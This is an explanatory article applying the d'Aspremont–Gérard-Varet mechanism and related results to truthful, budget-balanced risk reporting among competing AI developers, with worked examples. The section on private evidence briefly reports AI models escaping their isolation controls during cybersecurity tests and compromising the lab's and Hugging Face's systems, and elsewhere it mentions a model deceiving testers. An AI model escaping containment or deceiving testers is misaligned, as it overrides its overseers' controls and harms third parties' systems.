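# Budget-balanced payments for truthful risk reports from competing AI developers: the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism and correlated risk

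## What developers know, why they might misreport it, and what a mechanism can do

Companies that build frontier AI models learn things about the danger of their own work that outsiders cannot easily check. When several of these companies must decide together whether to slow down, each one's report of the danger affects the decision, and each may gain by misreporting it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules for such situations. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into a decision and a set of payments. For example, a sealed-bid auction turns bids into a winner and a price.

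The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet (AGV) mechanism is a rule of this sort for group decisions. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published it in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same idea independently. The mechanism pays each participant the expected effect of its report on the others, and the participants fund the payments themselves, so no money enters or leaves the group. For example, a company would collect money from its rivals for a warning that would, on average, spare them a large loss. Whether such payments make honest reporting the best choice for each company depends on what it can guess about the others' findings and on what it stands to lose.

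### The 2026 debate on pacing

In 2026 the leading AI developers (companies building frontier AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) began to argue publicly for slowing down together, or "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. They said the obstacle was competition, which puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

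Their employers soon took up the theme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

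Developers have had less success agreeing on a method. In the autumn Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to support any of them. The latest statements date from November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause but outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary of 2 December, discusses both positions.

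*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a model with illustrative numbers to show why developers should slow down together. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule extends that to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without any government. At low risk the firms race, at high risk pacing is the only equilibrium, and at intermediate risk either can happen. Both firms in that model know how large the risk is, but real developers each have only part of the information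 needed to judge it.

### Private evidence and the temptation to shade it

A developer's *estimate* is its private information about risk, which game theorists call the developer's "type". Internal test results are the clearest example. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Until a developer publishes such a finding, outsiders have little information about the risk.

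Incidents inside the labs are private evidence too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers also know what their unreleased models can do. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer lag between building a capability and deploying it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can pull further ahead before its rival can respond.

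Developers have a commercial motive to understate risk. A developer that reports low risk can keep releasing models, and Gan points out that each lab bears only part of the risk its own speed adds while keeping the better odds of winning the market. However, Amodei argues that job candidates and customers reward responsible practices, and that rivals then copy them. This may well discipline conduct that recruits can observe, but it has much less effect on how a developer reports a test result that only a few employees have seen.

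A developer can also gain by overstating risk, since an alarming report may slow everyone. A developer that has fallen behind gains time to catch up, and established companies may gain protection from newcomers. Critics of the pacing campaign suspect such motives. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Neither criticism is evidence that a developer has inflated a risk estimate. But even a developer with a sincere warning has the problem that listeners can see what it would gain if they believed the warning.

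The law is a separate obstacle. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still unresolved in mid-November, over whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. Payments among competitors are unlikely to make such cooperation easier to defend legally. The economic question is what those payments could achieve if the law allowed them.

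### A joint delay in numbers

The simplest collective decision of this kind is a *joint delay*, where either all developers postpone a release for more safety work or none does. For example, two developers make a joint delay if both hold back their next model for six months, but not if only one does.

In this example, one developer leads and the other follows, and each has a low, medium or high estimate of the risk in its own next model. The leader always loses from a delay because its lead shrinks, but it loses less when its model needs the extra work. Its loss is 8 units of money after a low estimate, 5 after a medium one and 2 after a high one. The follower always gains because it can catch up, and its gain is 3 units after a low estimate, 6 after a medium one and 9 after a high one. The table gives the sum of the two developers' payoffs from a delay. If there is no delay, both payoffs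 are zero.

| | Leader low (−8) | Leader medium (−5) | Leader high (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follower low (+3)** | −5 | −2 | +1 |
| **Follower medium (+6)** | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| **Follower high (+9)** | +1 | +4 | +7 |

The *efficient decision* is the one with the largest total payoff to the participants. Here, a delay is efficient in the six cells with a positive sum. When both estimates are medium, for example, the follower gains 6 from a delay and the leader loses 5.

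That sum includes only the participants. When the follower's estimate is low and the leader's is medium, the total is −2 and the efficient decision is to carry on. Carrying on would still count as "efficient" even if a delay would also spare the public harm worth 10, because the table leaves out the public. Models of the AI race also leave out harm to the public. Gan notes that the labs' joint optimum differs from the social optimum because it ignores consumers and losses outside the labs' own stakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Someone has to represent the public for harm to it to affect the decision. A government could join as a participant or charge for the risk, as in Cristian Trout's proposal for a fee based on developers' and experts' estimates.

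Without payments, both developers in the table have reason to lie. If both estimates are medium, honest reports lead to a delay that costs the leader 5, and the leader can prevent it by reporting "low". If instead the leader's estimate is low and the follower's is medium, honest reports lead to no delay, but the follower can obtain one, worth 6 to it, by reporting "high".

### What the payments have to do

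A *transfer* is a payment to a participant, negative if the participant pays; a follower that hands over 5 has a transfer of −5. The theory of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, assumes a *quasi-linear payoff*, which is the value of the decision plus the money received:

$$v_i(x;\theta_i)+t_i,$$

where $x$ is the decision, $\theta_i$ is developer $i$'s estimate and $t_i$ is its transfer. Each unit of money is always worth the same. A leader that loses 5 from a delay and receives 6 is therefore 1 better off, whether it is flush with cash or close to bankruptcy.

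A mechanism can make honesty optimal in a stronger or a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, a truthful report is best whatever the others report. In the weaker sense, called *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, each participant maximises its expected payoff by reporting truthfully if the others do. A leader with a medium estimate then reports "medium" because no other answer earns it more on average, given what an honest follower might report. Once it saw the follower's actual report, it might still find that a different answer would have earned it more.

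*Budget balance* means that the transfers sum to zero for every combination of reports. If the leader receives 4, the follower pays 4. *Interim participation* means that a developer is willing to join after learning its own estimate. A leader that has found its model to be fairly safe may be unwilling to join, since it expects to lose from any scheme that is likely to delay it.

### Why the strongest form of honesty breaks the budget

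The best-known scheme, called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), achieves the stronger form of honesty. It collects reports, chooses the decision with the largest total reported value, and pays each participant the sum of the values the others reported for that decision. A participant's own value plus this payment equals the group's total, with the others' values taken as reported. A truthful report leads the scheme to choose the decision that maximizes this total, so a participant can't gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

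In the table, a follower with a medium estimate no longer wants to push a low-estimate leader into a delay, because the follower would gain 6 from the delay but pay the leader's reported loss of 8. The leader also doesn't want to block a delay when both estimates are medium, because it loses 5 from the delay but receives a payment of 6.

The payments do not sum to zero. With two medium estimates, the leader receives 6 and the follower pays 5, so an outside party must supply 1. With two high estimates, the shortfall is 7. Without changing anyone's incentives, the scheme can charge each participant an extra amount that depends only on the others' reports. Clarke's version charges each participant the value the others could have obtained in its absence. This turns the deficit into a surplus. With two medium estimates, the follower still pays 5 but the leader receives nothing.

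In this example, no adjustment to the transfers can balance the budget while keeping truth best whatever the other developer reports. For truth to be best, a developer's transfer cannot change with its own report while the decision stays the same, because the developer would then pick the report that pays better. Given the table, budget balance between two developers then leaves only a single price that the follower pays the leader for a delay, apart from any fixed sum. That price must be at least 6 to stop a medium-estimate follower from claiming "high" against a low-estimate leader, but at most 5 to stop a medium-estimate leader from claiming "high" against a low-estimate follower just to collect it.

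D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet noted that an efficient scheme of the VCG type often cannot balance its budget, except in cases with a special quadratic form of payoff. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in their 1979 book on public decisions, and Mark Walker, in a 1980 article, showed that when participants' values can vary widely enough, no scheme can be efficient, balance its budget, and make truthful reporting the best choice in all circumstances.

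A wealthy outside funder could cover this shortfall, but competing developers have no obvious funder. An administration that sees their request for a legal exemption as an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to subsidize their payments. A surplus is also a problem. In the table, an outsider could collect 6 from the follower at each delay, pass 5 to the leader and keep 1, and both developers would report honestly. But when both estimates are medium, the delay is worth only 1 to the pair, so the outsider takes the whole gain. Refunding the money does not help, because developers who expect a refund take it into account when they report.

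### Beliefs about others, and stakes in what others know

The AGV mechanism balances the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee, Bayesian incentive compatibility. Its payments use the *expected* effect of a report on the other developers, whereas VCG uses the effect on the values they actually report. Expectations depend on beliefs, so what a developer can infer about its rivals from its own estimate now matters.

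Estimates are *independent* when a developer assigns the same probabilities to the others' estimates whatever its own estimate is. If a danger comes from a quirk of one company's training data, finding it gives that company no reason to expect trouble at a rival. Even d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, whose balanced formula relies on independence, called it very restrictive. Estimates are *correlated* when a developer's own estimate changes what it expects the others to have found. A company that catches its model deceiving testers may well suspect that rivals with similar training methods have caught theirs. Amodei was treating the risks as correlated when he urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

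Correlation is easily confused with shared losses, a separate complication that concerns payoffs. A developer has *private stakes* when its payoff from a decision depends only on its own estimate. The leader in the table has private stakes. With a medium estimate, it loses 5 from a delay whatever the follower has found. There is a *shared loss* when a developer's payoff also depends on what the others know (economists call these "interdependent" or "common" values). For example, if a rival's model could cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry, the rival's test results affect how much a delay is worth to everyone.

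Correlated estimates and shared losses can each occur without the other. Suppose two developers use the same training method, and a failure would harm only the customers and finances of the company whose model failed. Their estimates are correlated, but their stakes are private. Now suppose one developer tests for cyberattacks and the other for biological weapons, their results are unrelated, and either kind of disaster would shut both companies down. Their estimates are independent, but they share the loss. The AGV formula was designed for settings with neither feature, while frontier AI plausibly has both, since developers use similar methods and, in Gan's model as in that of Fudenberg and Koh, a catastrophe ends the prospects of every lab.

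## Two developers with independent estimates: the mechanism works

Two developers are enough to show how the AGV formula works when estimates are independent and stakes are private. Each developer is about to release a model and has run its own safety tests. The dangers come from quirks in how each developer trained its model, and a failure would harm only the developer whose model failed.

A joint delay costs a developer sales but gives it time to repair its model. The delay is worth a net −3 units of money to a developer with a low estimate of its risk, +1 to one with a medium estimate and +5 to one with a high estimate. Each estimate has probability 1/3. The same values apply to both developers because they are in the same position, unlike the leader and the follower in the earlier example. The table gives the sum of their gains from a delay.

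| | Developer 2 low (−3) | Developer 2 medium (+1) | Developer 2 high (+5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 low (−3)** | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| **Developer 1 medium (+1)** | −2 | +2 | +6 |
| **Developer 1 high (+5)** | +2 | +6 | +10 |

A delay is efficient in the six cells where the sum is positive. If the developers always decide efficiently, their combined gain averages 28/9, or about 3.1.

Without payments, the developers will not always make the decision that is best for the pair, because a developer with a medium estimate does better by exaggerating. If it reports "medium" and its rival is honest, a delay follows only when the rival reports "medium" or "high", so its expected payoff is 2/3. If it reports "high", a delay is certain and its payoff is 1. Developers with low or high estimates have no reason to lie, since "low" already makes a delay as unlikely as possible and "high" makes it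 certain. When one developer has a medium estimate and the other a low one, the exaggeration causes a delay that loses the pair 2. This happens with probability 2/9, so exaggerating lowers the pair's expected payoff by 4/9.

### The formula

Write $r_i$ for developer $i$'s report, $\theta_{-i}$ for the true estimates of all the others, and $d$ for a rule that picks the efficient decision given the reports. Theorem 6 of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet covers any number $n$ of participants. Developer $i$ receives

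$$t_i(r)=g_i(r_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j(r_j),$$

where

$$g_i(r_i)=E\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\big(d(r_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_j\big)\Big].$$

The term $g_i(r_i)$ is the others' expected value from the decision when $i$ reports $r_i$ and they report honestly. The formula subtracts the average of the others' $g$ terms from it. According to the theorem, if the estimates are independent, these transfers balance the budget and make the mechanism Bayesian incentive compatible. In the journal article, the transfer is a string of integrals. *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a companion chapter by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that also appeared in 1979, gives the compact version with a $g$ for each participant.

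In the example, $g$ takes three values:

- A report of "low" leads to a delay only if the other developer has a high estimate, so $g(\text{low})=\tfrac13\cdot 5=\tfrac53$.
- A report of "medium" leads to a delay if the other has a medium or high estimate, so $g(\text{medium})=\tfrac13(1+5)=2$.
- A report of "high" always leads to a delay, so $g(\text{high})=\tfrac13(-3+1+5)=1$.

The most alarming report earns the least because $g$ measures how a report affects the other developer. Reporting "high" instead of "medium" adds a delay only when the other developer has a low estimate and loses 3 from it. That happens a third of the time, so $g$ drops by 1. A developer with a medium estimate would gain only 1/3 on average from the extra delays, so it no longer benefits from exaggerating.

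With two developers, the average of the others' $g$ terms is the rival's $g$, so developer 1 receives $g(r_1)-g(r_2)$ and developer 2 receives the negative of that. The next table gives developer 1's transfer.

| | Developer 2 reports low | Developer 2 reports medium | Developer 2 reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 reports low** | 0 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| **Developer 1 reports medium** | +1/3 | 0 | +1 |
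| **Developer 1 reports high** | −2/3 | −1 | 0 |

No payment exceeds 1, although a delay can be worth 5 to a developer. A developer that reports "high" pays its rival unless the rival reports "high" too. If its estimate really is high, it is willing to pay because reporting "high" guarantees a delay.

The formula does not guarantee payments this small. In a two-person example in the companion chapter, a participant who values the decision at 30 has to pay 43.

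### Why the budget balances

The transfers of all $n$ participants sum to zero. Each $g_j(r_j)$ appears once with a plus sign, in $j$'s own transfer, and once in each of the other $n-1$ transfers, multiplied by $-1/(n-1)$. Those $n-1$ terms add up to $-g_j(r_j)$, which cancels the $g_j(r_j)$ in $j$'s own transfer.

The budget balances even if every developer lies or the probabilities are wrong. The bill is split equally for convenience, but any division would balance the budget as long as the other developers pay the whole of each $g_j$.

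### Why honesty pays

Suppose that the others report honestly. Developer $i$'s true estimate is $\theta_i$, and it considers reporting $r_i$. The argument has four steps.

1. *The subtracted part does not matter.* It depends only on the others' reports, so nothing $i$ reports can change it. Call its expected value $c_i$.

2. *Add the value of the decision to the payment.* Developer $i$'s expected payoff is

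$$E\big[v_i(d(r_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_i)\big]+g_i(r_i)-c_i.$$

The developer can add the two amounts only because its utility is quasi-linear, meaning a unit of money is always worth the same to it, even after it has paid the subtracted part.

3. *Merge the two expectations.* The payoff becomes

$$E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}v_k\big(d(r_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_k\big)\Big]-c_i,$$

where the sum now runs over everyone, including $i$. Independence enters here. The expectation in step 2 uses the probabilities that $i$ assigns to the others' estimates after seeing its own. The expectation inside $g_i$ uses the probabilities written into the rules. The two merge only if they are the same, and independence makes them the same whatever $i$ has found. With correlated estimates, a developer's own findings would shift the first set of probabilities and leave the formula computing the wrong average.

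4. *Compare reports.* Apart from the constant $c_i$, developer $i$ now receives the expected total payoff of the whole group. Whatever the others' estimates turn out to be, the rule $d$ picks the decision with the largest true total if $i$ reports $\theta_i$. Any other report leads to the same total or a smaller one. If this holds in every case, it also holds on average, so truth is optimal.

The mechanism also relies on private stakes. If the others' payoffs depended on what $i$ had found, the decision's value to them in $g_i$ would be calculated as if $i$'s report were true, so a lie would distort the payment itself.

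The d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet chapter points out that independence also prevents developers from strategically misreporting their beliefs about rivals. If those beliefs varied with a developer's own estimate, whoever runs the mechanism would have to ask for them, and the developer might lie. Under independence, the beliefs are the same for every estimate, so the mechanism needs only one set of probabilities.

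The table below checks the result for all nine combinations of true estimate and report. Each cell is the developer's expected value from the decision plus $g$ of its report, before subtracting the rival's $g$.

| True estimate | Reports low | Reports medium | Reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | −1 + 5/3 = **2/3** | −2 + 2 = 0 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| **Medium (+1)** | 1/3 + 5/3 = 2 | 2/3 + 2 = **8/3** | 1 + 1 = 2 |
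| **High (+5)** | 5/3 + 5/3 = 10/3 | 10/3 + 2 = 16/3 | 5 + 1 = **6** |

The truthful report, in bold, is the best in every row by at least 2/3. Subtracting the rival's $g$, which averages 14/9, lowers every cell by that amount. A developer with a low estimate then expects −8/9, which is a reason to stay out if it already knows its estimate. Averaged over the three possible estimates, each developer expects 14/9, half of the largest possible total.

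### How the formula relates to VCG

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved the theorem somewhat differently, starting from the VCG payment and asking what extra charge a scheme could add without giving participants a reason to lie. In VCG, a participant's extra charge depends only on the others' reports. If truthful reporting only has to be best on average, it is enough that the *expected* charge does not depend on the participant's own report. They call such a charge "subjectively discretionary".

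When a developer reports "high", VCG pays it −3, +1 or +5, depending on the other developer's report. The AGV formula credits it with the average of these payments, 1, in all three cases, so it faces the same incentives on average. But its $g$ term no longer depends on the other developer's report, so the two developers can fund each other's terms without an outsider.

The companion chapter also proves a converse. When estimates are independent and payoffs vary smoothly with them, every efficient and balanced scheme that is Bayesian incentive compatible consists of the AGV transfers plus side payments. The side payments sum to zero, and a participant's report does not affect the expected value of its own side payment. A designer can therefore change who bears the risk, but not how a developer's expected transfer varies with its report.

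### Origins

The idea began with the problem of river pollution. *Regional externalities and efficient decentralization under incomplete information*, a revised version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's 1975 discussion paper, describes one region whose pollution damages another. Only the first region knows its cleanup cost, and only the second knows how much damage it suffers. An agency asks both for their costs and sets pollution at the level that minimizes the total declared cost. Henri Smets had proposed a scheme for this problem in 1973 that gave the regions good incentives but could leave the agency with a surplus or a deficit.

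The paper shows that, in its model, no scheme can balance the budget if a region's declaration must not affect its own refund. A balanced scheme does exist if beliefs are independent and the declaration only has to leave the refund unchanged on average.

In the same year, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet extended the result from two regions to any number of firms that share an input supplied by a central agency (*Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*). They assumed that the agency knows what each firm believes about the others, and warned in a footnote that firms might otherwise misreport their beliefs. The 1979 theorem then covered collective decisions in general.

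Arrow's version appeared in 1979 too, in the essay "The property rights doctrine and demand revelation under incomplete information". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) also credits it as independent work. This is why some textbooks add an A for Arrow and write "dAGVA". Narahari's *Bayesian Mechanisms* (2012) lists two more names for it, the expected externality mechanism and the expected Groves mechanism.

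### Truth is an equilibrium, but not always the best reply

The mechanism solves the problem that VCG left open. In the example, both developers report honestly, they delay exactly when a delay is worth more to them than it costs, and no outsider has to put in or take out money.

But honesty maximizes a developer's payoff only on average, and only if its rival is honest too. Suppose developer 1 has a low estimate and learns, before it reports, that developer 2 has reported "low". There will be no delay whether developer 1 reports "low" or "medium", but "medium" earns it 2 instead of 5/3, so it lies. A developer with a high estimate is similarly tempted if it knows that its rival has reported "medium" or "high", because it can report "medium", still get the delay and save 1. Reports therefore have to stay sealed until both are in, and a leak from a rival's testing team could remove the incentive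 to be honest.

A dishonest rival causes the same problem. If developer 2 always reported "high", developer 1's best report would be "medium" whatever it had found.

No other balanced scheme could remove this weakness for both developers while keeping the decision efficient. As with the leader and the follower, no single price for a delay can meet every requirement. Here each developer would have to pay exactly 1 for a delay that its report causes. When both report "medium", both would owe 1 and neither would receive anything, so the payments would not balance.

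A balanced scheme can, however, make truth the best reply for one of the developers. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) describes an alternative that collects all reports at once but processes them in a fixed order. Whenever a report changes what another participant can expect from the decision, that participant pays the reporter the amount of any gain or receives from the reporter the amount of any loss.

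When the scheme processes developer 1's report first, it pays developer 2 for its effect on the value that developer 1 actually reported. Developer 2 then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever developer 1 reports. For developer 1, truthful reporting is still best only on average over developer 2's possible reports. The payments are also larger, up to 19/9 in this example instead of 1.

### How much a developer must trust its rival

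An equilibrium is more convincing if it depends less on each developer trusting the other. Csóka notes that in a two-person AGV mechanism, a participant that reports honestly has a guaranteed expected payoff, measured before it learns its own estimate, whatever the other does. In the example, this payoff is 14/9.

Suppose developer 2 reports "low", truthfully or not. An honest developer 1 then gets a delay only if its own estimate is high, and this outcome rule is worth 5/3 to it on average. It also pays $g(\text{low}) = 5/3$, which cancels that value and leaves it with the average of its own $g$ term, 14/9. The same happens if developer 2 reports "medium" or "high", because with two developers the rival's $g$ is defined as the average value of the rival's report to an honest developer 1.

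Every equilibrium is therefore efficient. In any equilibrium, each developer gets at least 14/9, because it could secure that much by reporting honestly. Together they get at least 28/9, which is the most any decision rule can produce, so the decisions must be the efficient ones.

In this example the case for honesty is stronger still, because truth is the *only* equilibrium. The reasoning runs as follows:

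- Developers with medium or high estimates always do better by reporting "medium" than "low". So at most a third of reports are "low".
- Given that, "medium" is the best report for a developer with a medium estimate. At least a third of reports are therefore "medium".
- A developer with a low estimate prefers "low" to "medium" once the chance of a "medium" report from its rival exceeds 1/9. It does, so this developer is honest too.
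- A developer with a high estimate prefers "high" to "medium" once the chance of a "low" report exceeds 1/5. That chance is now 1/3.

So neither developer has to assume the other is honest. It is enough for each to be rational, know the payoffs and probabilities, and expect the other to reason the same way.

This protection does not extend to larger groups. In Csóka's example with three participants, each values a project at −6 or +10 with equal probability, and if all report honestly, each has an expected payoff of 3. An honest participant's average falls to 1 if the other two submit identical reports and rises to 5 if they submit different ones. With three participants, each pays an equal share of the total effect that the others' reports have on everyone, and that share can differ from the effect on itself. Csóka also constructs a case in which participants who repeatedly rule out inferior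 strategies end up discarding every efficient outcome. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium in larger groups, but a developer has more reason to worry about what the others will do.

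## A developer that already knows its estimate may refuse to join

The AGV payments give a developer a reason to report honestly once it has joined, but a developer with a low estimate would rather not join. Suppose the two developers run their safety tests before deciding whether to take part. If either refuses, there is no delay and no payment, so refusing is worth 0. Joining is worth −8/9 to a developer with a low estimate, 10/9 to one with a medium estimate and 40/9 to one with a high estimate. Because a developer with a low estimate does better by refusing, the mechanism does not satisfy interim participation.

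A developer with a low estimate loses because its rival's high estimate forces it into a delay a third of the time, at an average cost of 1, and it receives an average transfer of only 1/9.

If developers with low estimates don't join, the mechanism also stops working as designed for those who do. Any two developers that join will delay, so one with a high estimate can report "medium" and still get the delay without paying for it. Everyone who joins then reports "medium", and nobody pays. The mechanism becomes a simple veto, under which the developers delay only if both want to. They miss the cases where one estimate is low and the other high, in which a delay would be worth 2 to the pair. Those cases arise 2/9 of the time, so the average combined gain falls from 28/9 to 24/9.

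### Why no other balanced scheme satisfies everyone

Different payments cannot solve the problem if the decision must stay efficient. A developer with a low estimate must expect a payoff of at least 0, or it will refuse to join. That also sets a minimum payoff for developers with the other two estimates, because a developer can always report a lower estimate than its true one.

Under the efficient rule, a report of "low" leads to a delay with probability 1/3. A delay is worth 4 more to a developer with a medium estimate than to one with a low estimate (+1 against −3). If the developer with the medium estimate reported "low", it would get 4/3 more than a developer with a low estimate gets, so it must get at least that much by reporting honestly. A report of "medium" leads to a delay with probability 2/3, so by the same reasoning a developer with a high estimate must get at least 8/3 more than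 one with a medium estimate.

| Estimate | Chance of a delay | Least payoff that works | Payoff under AGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (−3)** | 1/3 | 0 | −8/9 |
| **Medium (+1)** | 2/3 | 4/3 | 10/9 |
| **High (+5)** | 1 | 4 | 40/9 |

The three estimates are equally likely, so each developer needs an average of

$$\tfrac13\left(0+\tfrac43+4\right)=\tfrac{16}{9}.$$

The delays create only 14/9 per developer. Balanced payments can only redistribute that money, so the pair is 4/9 short whatever the payments are.

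An outsider could close the gap by contributing a flat 4/9 each time, if it also redesigned the payments. Keeping the AGV payments and topping them up would cost four times as much, because each developer would have to receive 8/9 whatever it reported. A top-up that depended on the reports would tempt developers to lie.

Without an outsider, the developers can give up a little efficiency instead. When one report is low and the other high, they could delay with probability 2/3 rather than always. Reporting "low" then leads to fewer delays, which makes it less attractive to a developer with a higher estimate. The minimum payoffs fall to 0, 8/9 and 32/9. Their average is 40/27, which is exactly what the modified decisions create. This scheme keeps 20/21 of the full gain, the most that any voluntary and balanced scheme can achieve in this example. If the costs and benefits of a delay grow in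 proportion to its length, the developers could replace the lottery with a shorter delay, such as four months instead of six.

### The same limit in bargaining and public goods

The best-known result of this kind concerns a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assumed that the two valuations are independent, that their ranges overlap and that every value within each range is possible. They proved that no mechanism can then meet four conditions at once: trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more, both sides report their valuations honestly, both are willing to take part once they know their valuations, and no outside subsidy is needed. Their introduction describes AGV as meeting all of these conditions except willing participation.

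The leader and the follower in the opening example resemble a seller and a buyer, since a delay transfers part of the leader's head start to the follower. If all their estimates are equally likely, efficient delays create an average value of 2, but getting both developers to report honestly and join willingly requires 8/3.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible:

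$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1}\big(1-F_2(t)\big)F_1(t)\,dt.$$

Here $F_1(t)$ is the probability that the seller's valuation is below $t$, $F_2(t)$ is the same for the buyer, $b_1$ is the seller's highest possible valuation and $a_2$ is the buyer's lowest. If both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy is 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade. Without the subsidy, the best the two can do is trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which preserves about 84 percent of the gain.

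The theorem does not necessarily hold when there are only a few possible valuations. In a counterexample from the same article, the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 then works perfectly, because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. With three possible estimates per developer, finding out whether a solution exists requires a calculation like the one above.

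A joint delay also resembles a public good, such as a bridge, which everyone gets if anyone does. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, explains why voluntary payments don't cover the cost of such goods. People who value the good highly have to keep some of their benefit, or they would claim to value it less. Because the scheme cannot count on collecting that benefit, an outside party has to pay the rest of the cost.

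Larger groups make this worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the probability of providing the good falls to zero under any feasible mechanism as the number of participants grows (cited in Kosenok and Severinov, 2004, *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*).

The delay example follows the same pattern if every developer has a veto. With three developers, each still needs 16/9 (about 1.78) on average, but efficient delays create only about 1.37 for each. With very many developers, a delay is almost certain whatever any one of them reports. It is worth 1 to the average developer, but every developer can claim a low estimate and demand 3 in compensation.

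These results depend heavily on two of their assumptions. The first is that the developers' estimates are independent. If the estimates are correlated, all the requirements can often be met at once with three or more developers. The second is that money has a constant value. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their choices enough.

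### Signing before the tests

The problem disappears if the developers commit before they learn their estimates. Each then expects 14/9 from the AGV mechanism and 0 without it, so both join. Economists call this *ex ante participation*.

It also works for developers in unequal positions. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) proves that if a balanced scheme keeps participants honest, fixed side payments can divide its expected surplus in any way the group likes. The leader and the follower need such a payment because, with equally likely estimates, the plain AGV formula gives the leader an expected 14/3 and the follower −8/3, so the follower would refuse even before running its tests. If the leader pays the follower a fixed 11/3 at signing, each expects 1.

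It is probably too late for this kind of agreement to cover existing models. OpenAI had evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing it, and other developers also test their models before release. An agreement would have to cover models that nobody has trained yet.

Even then, a developer would have some idea of what its tests are likely to show, from its earlier models and its own methods. A vague idea does no harm. Suppose a developer thinks that its estimate will be low with probability $p$, and that medium and high are equally likely otherwise. If its rival joins and still expects the original probabilities, the developer expects

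$$-\tfrac{8}{9}p+\tfrac{25}{9}(1-p),$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below 25/33, or about 76 percent. A developer would have to be fairly sure of its own safety before it refused to sign. Unfortunately, a company that trusts its safety methods may be exactly that sure, and its refusal would tell the others something about what it expects to find.

The agreement also has to bind developers after the results come in. A developer with a low estimate then expects to lose 8/9 and would like to withdraw. If each developer posts a deposit of more than 8/9 at signing, it will stay until the reports are due. The deposit has to exceed 7/3 to stop it from withdrawing afterwards, because a developer with a low estimate loses 7/3 when its rival's estimate is high. The delay costs it 3, and it receives only 2/3.

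Such deposits would be harder to arrange in practice than in an example, because a court would have to enforce a contract in which competitors promise to hold back products, and the terms would have to describe models that do not exist yet.

### Compulsory participation

A law could require every developer to take part. The AGV mechanism would then work unchanged, even for developers that have finished their tests. A developer with a low estimate would still lose 8/9 on average. Redesigned payments could reduce that loss to 2/9, but no efficient and balanced scheme can reduce it further for both developers.

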